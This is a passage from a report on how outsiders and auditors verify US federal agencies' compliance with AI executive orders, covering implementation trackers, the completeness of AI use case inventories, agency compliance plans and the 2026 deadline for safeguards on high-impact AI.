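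Some decisions depended on evidence or interpretation that another researcher might not reproduce. For an AI task force at the Department of Health and Human Services, the evidence included Stanford HAI's own contact with the department. In another case, the Commerce Department had to start working with industry on ways to screen orders for synthetic genetic material. The tracker marks this as implemented, but its note describes the requirement as "in the process of being fulfilled". Either status would be defensible, since the requirement was to start an effort.

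#### Results at 90 and 180 days

The table compares the White House's claims of completion with the outside evidence. The 180-day figures come from Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* and include the requirements due by day 90.

| Status | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| White House reported as complete | 21 | 69 |
| Confirmed as implemented | 11 (52 percent) | 49 (71 percent) |
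| In progress | 8 (38 percent) | 11 (16 percent) |
| Not verifiably implemented | 2 (10 percent) | 9 (13 percent) |

Part of the White House's claim at 180 days was a general statement that everything due had been done. For at least three immigration requirements due in that period, including a programme to attract AI experts from overseas, the tracker contains no specific statement from the White House or the responsible department.

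The success rate at the 180-day check depends on what counts as success. It is 87 percent if work in progress counts, as it did in Stanford HAI's headline figure of 90 percent at 90 days, and 71 percent if only full, confirmed implementation counts. In total, the researchers had confirmed implementation of 54 of the 150 requirements, or 36 percent, but many of the 150 were not yet due.

The 27 percent implementation rate for the earlier orders and the 71 percent rate for Biden's are not directly comparable, so they don't show that implementation rose. The 71 percent covers only requirements that were due and that the White House had reported as complete, whereas Lawrence and colleagues rated almost everything in their three texts. They could also mark a continuing duty as implemented, while the later tracker put such duties under "in progress". Stanford HAI found that the government reported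 its work much more openly than before, so some of the higher rate may reflect better reporting rather than more work.

### GAO's review of 13 requirements

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined 13 requirements from the same order and rated all of them fully implemented as of June 2024. The auditors described the Stanford tracker as similar work based on public data, but they chose a smaller set of requirements, saw different evidence and applied a different test than the tracker did.

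GAO selected requirements that were due by the end of March 2024, affected the management of AI or the hiring of AI staff across the government, and had clear deliverables. All 13 were tasks for central offices such as OMB and the Office of Personnel Management. They included convening a council of chief AI officers, issuing guidance on agencies' use of AI and giving advice on pay for technical staff. Requirements with clear deliverables are easier to check and probably easier to complete, so selecting them tends to raise the completion rate.

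The criteria were slightly looser than they sound, because two of the 13 requirements had no due date in GAO's table and two others were only duties to consider something. GAO stated its scope and did not present the result as a rate for the whole order. Using Stanford's count of 150 requirements, 13 successes would mean that at least about 9 percent were met.

Better access helped GAO confirm work that outsiders might have had to leave unverified. OMB gave the auditors an invitation to the first meeting of the council of chief AI officers, and officials told them how often a separate body, the White House AI Council, had met. The auditors could also confirm which kinds of AI work the White House offices had chosen as hiring priorities. GAO checked that OMB's guidance to agencies existed and compared it with the nine topics the order said it should cover.

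GAO counted a requirement as fully implemented if the agency's evidence satisfied it completely, even if the agency missed the deadline. For example, GSA had until January 2024 to issue a framework for prioritizing new technologies in the government's security approval process for cloud services. It issued the framework on June 27, five months late, and GAO still rated the requirement as fully implemented. A checker who stopped collecting evidence at the end of May, as Stanford HAI did, would not have found the final framework.

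Some of the other successes required little new work. The order itself created the White House AI Council, so that requirement was met the day Biden signed it, although the council did later meet. OMB also had to issue yearly instructions for AI inventories. GAO gave it full credit for instructions from early 2023, before the order existed, and a draft update from March 2024, which OMB did not expect to finish until later that year. Under Stanford's rules, a yearly duty with only a draft update would probably have counted as "in progress".

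The order also told the Technology Modernization Board, which evaluates proposals for government technology projects, to consider prioritizing AI projects for funding. GSA officials said the board "verbally considered" this at two meetings in November 2023. Their statement is weak evidence on its own, but the managers of the Technology Modernization Fund called for proposals in February 2024, and six agencies had submitted some by June. Stanford HAI could not verify whether the State Department had considered changes to the exchange visitor list, as the order required, because there was no comparable public follow-up. An auditor able to interview the department's staff might have reached a different conclusion.

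| Checker | Requirements rated | Evidence | Continuing duties | Fully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence and colleagues | 45, covering three texts | Public documents | Can count as implemented | 27 percent |
| Stanford HAI at 180 days | 69 that were due and reported complete | Mainly public evidence apart from White House lists | Usually in progress | 71 percent |
| GAO | 13 on management and staffing | Agency documents and interviews | Can count as implemented | 100 percent |

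These totals do not show whether GAO and Stanford disagreed about any single requirement. Checking this would require matching the 13 items to their rows in the tracker and comparing the evidence as of the same date. That comparison would separate the effect of GAO's access from the effect of which items it selected.

GAO's access does not guarantee favourable findings. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review of earlier laws and orders, found that agencies had not met all their requirements. In the 2024 report, though, GAO went further than its evidence when it wrote, after several of the ratings, that an agency was now "better positioned" to achieve its goals. The auditors had checked that the councils, memos and plans existed, but had not measured whether these improved how the government used AI.

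### Tracking later orders

Stanford HAI last updated the statuses in its tracker of Biden's order in June 2024, and after Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, it announced that there would be no more updates. By its own counts, roughly 40 of the order's deadlines fell after the 180-day mark, and many of those requirements never received a status. One was a plan, due from the Department of Energy in July 2024, for tools to test whether AI models could help create nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The figure of 54 requirements out of 150 therefore reflects only the order's first six months.

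As of April 2026, Stanford HAI's list of its tracking projects ended with Biden's order and the accompanying OMB memo. It had no entry for Executive Order 14179, memo M-25-21 or the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025. Someone starting to track these newer documents could use GAO's 2025 list of 94 requirements, but would have to add the duties that apply only to individual agencies.

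The Action Plan does not fit the method well because it presents its measures as recommendations, so a search for "shall" would miss most of what the White House wanted agencies to do. A tracker could count each recommendation that names an agency and a specific product, such as a report or a proposed rule, and list the general aims separately. This would make the plan easier to check but would favour the kind of task that GAO found agencies had fully implemented. If an agency ignored a recommendation, the tracker should record no action rather than a breach of a mandate.

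#### The 2026 framework for access to new models

Outsiders have almost no way to track one measure in Trump's June 2026 order. The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before their release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

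Officials were instructed to create the framework, while companies could choose whether to take part, so the two commitments need separate checks. To check whether officials complied, an outsider would need the framework itself or a reliable description of its terms. Checking the companies would require knowing which firms had agreed to participate, which models they had provided, and when the government and the public each got access to each model. Without a list of participants, an outsider could not calculate a compliance rate, because the denominator would be unknown.

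Public events provide only indirect clues. Lawfare reported that OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, but this does not establish whether the request came under the framework or whether officials had tested the model beforehand. A company could announce that it had taken part, but outsiders would have to rely on its word unless the government confirmed it.

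Public evidence is consistent with any compliance rate from 0 to 100 percent among the companies. This secrecy does not mean that the framework has failed, since test results could reveal security weaknesses or trade secrets. But the government could withhold the results and still publish how many companies participate and how long it had access to each model, which would be enough to begin a tracker.

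## Completeness and accuracy of federal AI inventories

Outsiders have much more information when they check AI use case inventories, because federal agencies have to publish them. But an agency can publish an inventory that omits some of its AI or describes it wrongly. Outsiders must therefore check separately whether the agency published an inventory, whether the inventory lists every use it should (completeness) and whether the entries are true (accuracy).

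Anyone with a web browser and a list of the covered agencies can check whether each has published an inventory. Completeness is harder to check because a reader can't tell from an inventory which systems are missing. That takes another source of information about the agency's AI, such as contracts, privacy documents or interviews with staff. Checking accuracy requires records of the listed systems or access to the people who run them. GAO's auditors also call an inventory incomplete when its entries have blank fields, which are much easier to spot than a missing system.

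### Publication rates in 2022

Executive Order 13960 exempted only military, intelligence and independent regulatory agencies from publishing an AI inventory. The rest had until March 2022 to post one. Lawrence and colleagues searched for the inventories that autumn. To decide which agencies to count, they took 278 from a directory compiled for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, and removed the exempt ones, which left 220.

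Of those 220 agencies, 168 had no inventory. But the order did not specify whether an agency without any AI had to publish a statement saying so, and many small agencies may have had nothing to report. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation for agencies with more than 400 employees and for agencies that an earlier study had found using AI. They also calculated each rate twice, once counting bureaus such as the Federal Aviation Administration separately and once counting each department and its bureaus as one agency. A bureau counted as having published if its parent department's inventory included its AI uses.

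| Agencies counted | Bureaus | Total | No inventory | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Separate | 220 | 168 | 24 percent |
| All | Combined with parent | 78 | 61 | 22 percent |
| More than 400 employees | Separate | 125 | 78 | 38 percent |
| More than 400 employees | Combined with parent | 37 | 21 | 43 percent |
| Known to use AI | Separate | 49 | 23 | 53 percent |
| Known to use AI | Combined with parent | 23 | 11 or 12 | 48 or 52 percent |

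The last row has two possible figures because the paper's table and text are inconsistent. The table shows 11 of the 23 agencies without an inventory, but the text gives 11 as the number that had published one.

The publication rate ranges from 22 to 53 percent, depending on which agencies are counted. The higher figures measure compliance more fairly because they exclude agencies that may have had no AI, while the lower ones reasonably indicate how much the public could learn about the government as a whole. At least 47 percent of agencies known to use AI had published nothing, so a lack of AI cannot easily explain the low publication rate.

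The group of known users is also incomplete. It comes from a report for ACUS that covered 142 of the most significant departments, agencies and bureaus and recorded their AI uses as of 2019. The report counted only machine learning, which is narrower than the order's definition of AI. An agency that adopted its first AI system in 2021 and published nothing would be missing from the group.

### Checks against outside records

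The Department of Housing and Urban Development had posted a statement that it did "not currently have any relevant AI use cases", but the ACUS researchers had found at least one. A search for inventories would not have revealed this discrepancy. Lawrence and colleagues counted the department as compliant in the first four rows of the table, because it had posted something, and as non-compliant in the last two.

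The mismatch does not prove that the department's statement was false. The ACUS report was based on information about three years old and included AI that agencies were only considering. The order also exempted some research and any AI built into common commercial products. The department could have abandoned its project or decided that an exemption applied. To find out, a checker would have to ask what happened to that system.

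A clearer omission involved Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security. The agency uses a face recognition system called the Traveler Verification Service to check people entering and leaving the country. Homeland Security's inventory left out this system, though it included some of the agency's other AI uses. Secrecy is a very unlikely reason, since the agency had already published six privacy impact assessments of its entry and exit checks and built a public website about the technology.

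The Department of Energy listed 45 uses from three of its offices. An unlisted office that dealt with fossil fuels had advertised "over 60 AI-enabled projects underway" in 2020. Lawrence and colleagues considered the department's total implausible. They noticed that each of the three offices had named a single contact for all its entries, and suggested that other offices had never assigned anyone to the job. Some of the 60 projects may have been research that the order exempted, so the number missing is uncertain.

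In principle, a reviewer could estimate an inventory's completeness by comparing it with an outside source. If contracts revealed 40 AI systems and the inventory listed 30 of them, the estimate would be 75 percent. But the estimate is reliable only if systems found through contracts are as likely to be in the inventory as any others. Privacy documents have a similar limitation because they cover systems that handle personal information, so they would reveal little about software that analyses images of distant planets, for example.

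After Lawrence and colleagues released their findings in December 2022, eight agencies, including the housing department and the Small Business Administration, posted an inventory or an explanation for not having one. The researchers welcomed this but warned that formal compliance was not the goal.

### GAO's audit of 23 agencies

In its December 2023 audit, GAO examined the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty of them reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI for fiscal year 2022, with NASA and the Department of Commerce reporting the most. The other three reported none. Most of the uses were still at the planning stage, and agencies reported only about 200 as current.

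GAO compared the entries with the official instructions for preparing an inventory. Five agencies provided comprehensive information about each use they reported. The other 15 made errors or left out required information, such as a system's stage of development or whether the agency could release the entry to the public. Two inventories contained uses the agencies later decided were not AI.

The result for the five agencies covers only the uses they chose to report, so it does not show that they listed all their AI. An agency that reported no uses would have no entries for this kind of review to check. The total of 1,200 could therefore be too high, because it included some software that was not AI, or too low, because agencies had overlooked some systems.

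Ten of the 19 agencies that received recommendations agreed with them, and most of the rest partly agreed or took no position. The White House science office rejected its one recommendation, while OMB accepted one and disputed another. GAO counted four of the 35 recommendations as implemented by July 2025. OMB, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Transportation carried out those four, none of which concerned the quality of an inventory, as this full breakdown shows.

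| What GAO recommended | Number | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Add missing information to the AI inventory and follow the instructions | 15 | 0 |
| Plan how to bring AI uses into line with Executive Order 13960 or retire them | 10 | 0 |
| Review the agency's powers to regulate AI and send OMB a plan | 4 | 1 |
| Complete government-wide tasks, such as guidance and workforce planning | 6 | 3 |

One of the four successes has since lost much of its value. GAO had recommended that OMB publish a schedule for its AI guidance, and in July 2024 GAO accepted the deadlines in Biden's executive order as fulfilling that recommendation. Trump rescinded the order six months later.

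An "open" recommendation is one that GAO has not confirmed as complete, so the agency may still have acted on it. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its inventory but did not give GAO a copy to review. Homeland Security and the Department of Veterans Affairs submitted their 2023 inventories, and GAO found that both still had gaps. GAO's published notes on the 15 inventory recommendations end in August 2024, before agencies had to submit their 2024 inventories under more detailed instructions, so some agencies may have fixed the problems since then.

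### An entry that was not AI

Auditors can find blank fields by comparing an inventory entry with the instructions, but they have to examine the system itself to find out whether the entry is true. A separate GAO review, published in February 2024, examined how the Department of Homeland Security used AI for cybersecurity. The department had listed two such uses, but one of them, a threat-modelling tool called Automated Scoring and Feedback, "did not have the characteristics of AI", according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024).

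Homeland Security's technology office reviewed all 21 uses in the department's first AI inventory. But its officials told GAO that they did not independently verify the systems, as FedScoop's *DHS’s initial AI inventory included a cybersecurity use case that wasn’t AI* reported. They relied on the department's component agencies and existing IT oversight to ensure accuracy. GAO recommended that the department add steps to verify its entries, and the department agreed.

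Two entries on one subject are too few to estimate an error rate for the whole inventory, but the lack of verification affected all 21. The mistake also shows that an agency can lengthen its inventory by including ordinary software, so a longer inventory is not necessarily more complete.

An entry can also be accurate but uninformative. The Justice Department's 2025 inventory described the output of one FBI tool only as "text" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This is probably true, but readers can't learn from it what kind of text the tool produces or how agents might use it.

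### Missing inventories at the Small Business Administration

The Small Business Administration (SBA) was one of the 23 agencies in GAO's 2023 audit and received no recommendations. But in May 2026, GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* reported that the SBA had published no inventory for 2021 to 2024, so whatever it posted after the Stanford study was presumably an explanation rather than an inventory.

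The SBA adopted a machine learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes, but officials said they had believed the agency had no AI to report from 2021 to 2023. They had missed the tool because they asked about AI only within the office of the chief information officer. An auditor who relied on the agency's answer would also have missed it.

The failure in 2024 had a different cause. By then the SBA had created a form that staff anywhere in the agency could use to report AI, and had listed 21 uses internally, at various stages. The agency promised on its website to publish an inventory by December, but none appeared. Officials could not tell GAO why, or whether the agency had sent the list to OMB. The staff responsible had left, and nobody had documented the decisions.

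The SBA paused all its AI uses in March 2025 and published its first inventory on March 12, 2026, six weeks after the deadline. The inventory listed seven uses with 2025 operational dates. But officials told GAO that all seven were in early development and had no end users yet, so they considered the pause still in effect. A reader could easily conclude from the dates that the agency had been running seven AI systems.

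GAO recommended that the SBA put someone in charge of the inventory and write down its procedures. The SBA agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. A House bill, the *SBA AI Adoption Reporting Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would require the SBA to carry out the recommendation.

### What GAO found inside the tax agency

The most detailed check is of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). GAO auditors obtained the agency's internal and public AI inventories for *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026). In June 2025, the internal inventory listed 126 active uses, 77 of them still in development.

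Only about a fifth of this list is public. The IRS had marked 65 of the 126 uses as sensitive, exempt research or both, which left 61 that it could publish. The January 2026 inventory of its parent department, the Treasury, individually listed only 25 of these. IRS officials said that the staff responsible for certain uses, or the Treasury, had asked to withhold them. Outsiders could not tell which of the missing uses were legally exempt.

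#### Systems missing from the internal list

Even the internal inventory was incomplete. GAO looked for missing systems by reviewing documents and then interviewing the responsible officials. It found that the IRS had not listed the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, including with biometric technology. IRS officials said they hadn't known the company was using AI. The agency's criminal investigators also had several unlisted, contractor-supplied tools that gathered online information to help build cases. After GAO's inquiries, the investigators planned to add seven uses to the inventory.

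The investigators explained that they had found OMB's 2024 instructions unclear about commercial tools and may also have worried about revealing their methods to people outside law enforcement. IRS policy already required staff to report all AI internally, but neither the policy nor the agency's requests for new entries explicitly mentioned contractors' systems or law enforcement. GAO suggested that the IRS could list sensitive tools in general terms and keep the details in a separate inventory.

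Nobody knows how many other systems are missing. An IRS procurement official said the agency had not examined thousands of contracting documents. Searching them for "AI" would help, but contracts often describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology the supplier will use. GAO pointed out that the IRS had already bought contract management software with an AI search function, which was in the inventory. As of May 2025, officials had no plans to use it to search these documents.

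#### Errors and late entries

GAO found at least one problem in each of 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked a status or stage of development. The IRS had suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after losing staff, and officials said they would rather accept a partial entry than have no entry at all. This was reasonable for an overstretched team, since it could at least learn from a partial entry that the system existed. But it also meant that adding systems could increase the number of defective entries.

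GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what counts as one use. The IRS developed an AI system to help select tax returns for research audits. Two other business units later used it to select returns for audit based on the risk of unpaid tax. The IRS listed all three applications as a single use because they had a similar goal. GAO thought the IRS should list them separately, since each could affect different taxpayers and carry different risks. GAO's approach would increase the number of listed uses without any change in what the IRS was doing.

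Late entries also make growth harder to measure. The IRS's use of AI did expand quickly, with 84 of the 126 uses starting after May 2022. Its inventory appears to have grown more than twelvefold in less than three years, from the 10 uses reported in August 2022, but part of that increase came from late entries. The IRS had started 43 uses before August 2022 that it did not add to its internal inventory until 2023 or later. In November 2022, it began developing a tool to spot possible insider threats, which it did not add until June 2025.

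The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, which include checking entries more thoroughly and clarifying which systems staff must report. In February 2026, the IRS also issued a policy that explains when the rules apply to contractors' AI and to law enforcement.

### Why totals for 2025 differ

Federal agencies reported a total of 3,611 individual AI uses for 2025. Publications agree on this total but differ on how much it had grown. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gave an increase of 105 percent, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gave 69 percent.

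The difference comes from the 2024 total. Government Executive started from 1,757 uses, which is close to an early count by the federal chief information officer. In January 2025, Martorana's *AI in Action* (2025) reported more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* describes its consolidated 2024 list as current on December 16, 2024. A later count for 2024 has 2,133 uses at 41 agencies, so late submissions probably explain at least part of the gap. From the later figure, the increase to 3,611 is 69 percent. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) mixed the two 2024 totals by describing 3,611 as more than double 2,133.

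NASA also has a large effect on the growth rate. It reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, after it started including research and development projects that it had previously left out. A NASA spokeswoman said there had been no major change in the agency's actual use, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA in either year, the government's total rose by 51 percent.

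| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier count for 2024 | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105 percent |
| Later count for 2024 | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69 percent |
| Later count, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51 percent |

The number of agencies also varies. Government Executive reported 56 "submitting agencies", while Brookings counted 41 that documented individual uses. Neither publication explains the difference, but the other 15 may have submitted a return without listing any uses. An analyst who compared the 56 with the 41 agencies in the later 2024 count might wrongly conclude that 15 agencies had just begun to use AI, whereas Brookings found nine that reported uses for the first time.

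None of these totals shows how many AI systems the government is running. The 3,611 entries include planned systems and pilot projects, and about 9 percent are retired uses. The entries also omit the exempt defence and intelligence agencies and AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting initiative Trump launched in 2025, according to Brookings.

Agencies certify their use of AI in common commercial software in a separate, consolidated list, because OMB considers it impracticable to report every instance individually. Yet Government Executive found 102 individual entries involving versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Some of these may be specialised uses that belong in the main inventory, but agencies may also differ in which uses they report individually. An agency that gives a chatbot to 10,000 employees could report this in the consolidated list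 without adding to the count of 3,611.

The inventories can still be useful for broad comparisons. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) used them to show that 11 agencies' reported uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. GAO judged the data reliable enough for a general overview after checks such as looking for duplicate and missing entries. Finding out whether an agency has listed a particular system, or described it correctly, takes the kind of evidence GAO gathered at the IRS.

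Some agencies do not give each AI use a permanent identification number, as the rules require. This makes growth harder to measure, because an analyst cannot always tell a new system from an old one with a new name. Brookings matched just over 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. The remaining 2025 entries could be new systems, renamed ones or older ones that agencies had previously failed to report. Files can also change after publication. The Environmental Protection Agency first released its 2025 inventory on February 10, 2026, but the spreadsheet on its website is dated May 4, according to EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026). Anyone comparing totals therefore needs to record when they downloaded each file.

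## Nominal compliance in federal plans and risk safeguards

Besides their inventories, federal agencies must publish plans for following AI policy and keep records of the safeguards on their riskiest systems. Both are good places to look for nominal compliance, since an agency can publish an empty plan on time or avoid a safeguard by relabelling the system that needs it.

### The agency AI plans of 2021 and 2022

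Executive Order 13859 required agencies with regulatory powers to publish a plan for following OMB's guidance on regulating AI in the private sector. OMB provided a template for the plans, which were due in May 2021. Each agency had to list its legal powers to regulate AI, the AI-related information it collected on the organisations it regulated, any legal limits on collecting or sharing that information, regulatory barriers that outsiders had reported, and the regulatory actions it was considering.

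By November 2022, Lawrence and colleagues could find plans from only five of 41 agencies, or 12 percent. The five were the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency, and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The total of 41 was an estimate, because neither the order nor OMB had named the covered agencies. The researchers asked a member of the White House committee that was supposed to choose the agencies, but got no answer, so they counted the cabinet-level agencies, 19 independent regulators and USAID. The true rate would be higher if some of these agencies were not required to publish plans. But the Department of Transportation had no plan, and it would belong on almost any list of regulators because it oversees the safety of cars and civil aircraft.

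The five plans varied widely in detail. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that allowed it to regulate AI directly or indirectly, more than 32 active information collections, ten regulatory barriers and four planned actions. Lawrence and colleagues attributed this detail to work the health department had already done, including the Food and Drug Administration's action plan for AI in medical devices. The health department's plan was therefore good evidence of activity, but the requirement to publish it probably did not cause that activity.

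Lawrence and colleagues doubted that every agency had seriously looked for its regulatory powers. The Department of Energy's answer of "None" could be tested by searching the laws it administers for any that could apply to AI. This would be a better test than looking at the 45 AI uses in the department's own inventory, because the plan concerned the department's power over other people's AI. Finding such a law would show that the answer was wrong, but not whether the department had been careless or had read the law differently.

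### The compliance plans of 2024

OMB's memo M-24-10 gave agencies 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer and 180 days to publish a compliance plan for their own use of AI. An agency that used no covered AI and did not expect to use any could instead publish a statement saying so. In January 2025, Stanford HAI reported on how 266 agencies had responded, using material that was public by October 20, 2024.

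It found that 30 of 35 large agencies, or 86 percent, had published a plan or a statement. The 35 were the 24 agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act, which include all the cabinet departments, and 11 independent agencies with at least 1,000 employees. All 24 published a plan, five of them a few weeks late, but only six of the 11 independent agencies published either document.

Stanford HAI presented the rise from 12 to 86 percent as a significant improvement. But the two figures measure different things.

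| | 2022 figure | 2024 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the plan | Regulating AI in the private sector | The agency's own use of AI |
| Agencies counted | 41 that the order probably covered | 35 large agencies |
| What counted | A plan | A plan or a statement of no AI use |
| Time since the deadline | About 18 months | 26 days |
| Rate | 12 percent | 86 percent |

The 2024 rate is lower for a wider group of agencies. When Stanford HAI grouped bureaus with their parent departments, 55 of the 86 resulting agencies (64 percent) had published a document, but only 42 (49 percent) had published a plan. The difference in timing, however, makes the improvement look smaller, because agencies had had much longer to publish by the 2022 count. All five agencies with plans in 2022 are among the 24 large ones, so the number of plans in that group rose from five to 24, although the 2019 order may not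 have covered all 24. Publication clearly improved, but probably by less than the two percentages suggest.

#### What the plans contained

Stanford HAI also scored the content of the 42 plans. It reconstructed OMB's template from wording that agencies had repeated, then turned the template's 18 items into 58 indicators and marked each "yes", "partial" or "no". The plans gave much less information about how something would work than about whether it existed.

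| Content | Plans | Share of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned an AI governance body | 37 | 88 percent |
| Described the body's expected outcomes | 32 | 76 percent |
| Explained how it would achieve them | 14 | 33 percent |
| Reported internal guidance on generative AI | 25 | 60 percent |
| Reported safeguards for generative AI | 14 | 33 percent |
| Explained how the agency had put those safeguards in place | 9 | 21 percent |

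M-24-10 did not require a plan to cover every item in the template, so these gaps do not prove that agencies did nothing. Some plans made specific claims that an auditor could check. The Social Security Administration, for example, reported that it had blocked general staff access to outside generative AI services, and the State Department required a human to review everything its generative AI produced.

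The opposite error is to assume that a governance body is operating because a plan mentions one. All 24 large agencies, including the Small Business Administration (SBA), mentioned such a body in their 2024 plans. In September 2026, the SBA's inspector general reported that the agency had not convened its AI governance board or finished the board's charter, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). An earlier body may have met and then lapsed, but readers could not tell from the 2024 plan whether it ever met.

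#### Officials and budgets

Only 80 of the 266 agencies had publicly named a chief AI officer, though 33 of the 35 large ones had. Others may have reported an appointment to OMB without updating their websites. Of the 80 officers, 71 also held another senior job, such as chief information officer. Some told Stanford HAI that this was practical given the tight deadlines and limited money, while officers at larger agencies saw advantages in a full-time role. It is more important to ask how much time an officer spends on AI when they hold two jobs, though the second job alone does not make the appointment nominal.

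Requesting money commits an agency more than naming an official does, so budget requests can help show whether agencies are implementing their commitments. For fiscal year 2025, 94 agencies mentioned AI activities in their requests, and 60 of them listed those activities on a separate line. Only 18 explicitly requested funding for a chief AI officer. The Department of Defense proposed $435 million for its chief digital and AI officer, while the average request elsewhere was $270,000. However, a missing budget line is weak evidence of neglect, because an officer with two jobs may already have a salary and staff funded under another heading.

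Stanford HAI concluded from its interviews that short deadlines and a narrow focus on risk rules could encourage "compliance theater". It worried mainly that box-ticking would crowd out leadership in adopting AI, rather than that dangerous systems would escape control. It acknowledged that its study measured formal compliance and could not assess effectiveness.

High publication rates did not last. M-25-21 required agencies to publish new plans by September 30, 2025. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found only about 20, and reporters could not find plans for at least 11 of the roughly two dozen largest agencies. NASA and the Justice Department mentioned the government shutdown when asked, so some plans were probably late rather than abandoned.

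### Safeguards due by April 2026

A plan describes what an agency intends to do about risk. M-25-21 also required agencies to document, by April 3, 2026, that they had put seven minimum practices in place for each high-impact use of AI:

- testing before deployment
- a written impact assessment
- continued monitoring for poor performance and harm
- training for the staff who operate the system
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
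- a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- a way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate

Some of these safeguards are fairly demanding. An impact assessment must cover data quality, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and an independent reviewer's comments. The official who accepts the risk must sign it. An agency that cannot see a supplier's code must still test the system, for example by sending it queries and checking the answers.

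An agency with unfinished safeguards had three lawful exits.

| Exit | What the agency must do | What happens to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the use | Shut it down safely | It stops running |
| Obtain a waiver | Justify the waiver in writing, publish a summary and renew it every year | It keeps running without the waived safeguard |
| Decide that the use is not high-impact | For 15 categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, document the decision and publish a summary | It keeps running with none of the seven required |

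Relabelling is the easiest of the three options for an agency that wants to keep its system. It removes all seven requirements at once and doesn't expire, though the chief AI officer can revisit the decision. OMB also exempts small, short pilot projects if the chief AI officer has certified them and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable, which gives agencies another way to avoid the requirements for any system they can describe as a trial.

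### What agencies did at the deadline

In a report published on April 15, 2026, Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards. The data came from the 2025 inventories, which agencies had to post by late January, so the figure mostly describes records from shortly before the safeguards were due. The measure is also strict, because Brookings counted any use with even one gap and treated a safeguard "in process" as missing if the system was already running. The second rule is reasonable because testing required before deployment cannot still be in process afterward.

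FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about the deadline and compared their answers with any updated inventories. The table shows some results from its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What its inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | Nine safeguard fields completed for 90 deployed uses; four other uses retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
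| NASA | Its one high-impact use had proper safeguards | Monitoring still in progress; independent review not complete |
| Labor | It had no active uses that broke the rules | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| State | It had decommissioned nothing | One high-impact use retired; no information on appeals for two others |
| Energy | No response | Two deployed uses relabelled as not high-impact |
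| EPA | It was still confirming the status of its AI | One use relabelled; safeguards incomplete for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No response | No update |

NASA's public claim conflicts with its own inventory. The agency's spokesperson may have counted work that was still under way, or the inventory may have been slightly out of date. But an agency must finish an impact assessment, including an independent review, before deploying a high-impact system. If NASA was already using this one before the review was finished, it breached that requirement.

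The Department of Veterans Affairs did the most to complete its records, with 810 answers. Its systems include tools that help doctors review colonoscopy and breast exam results, so the safeguards matter to patients. It also has the majority of the government's high-impact uses, according to FedScoop, so its update alone could have greatly reduced the share with missing information. But the answers are only the department's own statements. An auditor could choose a few of the 90 entries at random and ask for the test results. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the department's 2024 inventory had described its protections for veterans in more detail than the 2025 version.

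FedScoop found that 17 of the 20 or so compliance plans from autumn 2025 described a process for granting waivers, but none reported a waiver. In April 2026, FedScoop described one. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. But the department also labelled the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it needed no waiver. The public record does not explain the contradiction.

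#### Homeland Security's late update

In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security classed 51 of its active AI uses as high-impact and another 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 51 was Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers had used since May 2025 to identify people from their faces or fingerprints. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the department's arrest and deportation agency, had not finished the app's impact assessment or set up monitoring for harm, a fail-safe or an appeal process.

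The department updated its inventory in July, more than three months after the deadline. By then it had filled in most of the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The update does not show whether the safeguards were in place by April 3 or whether the department kept running systems it should have stopped.

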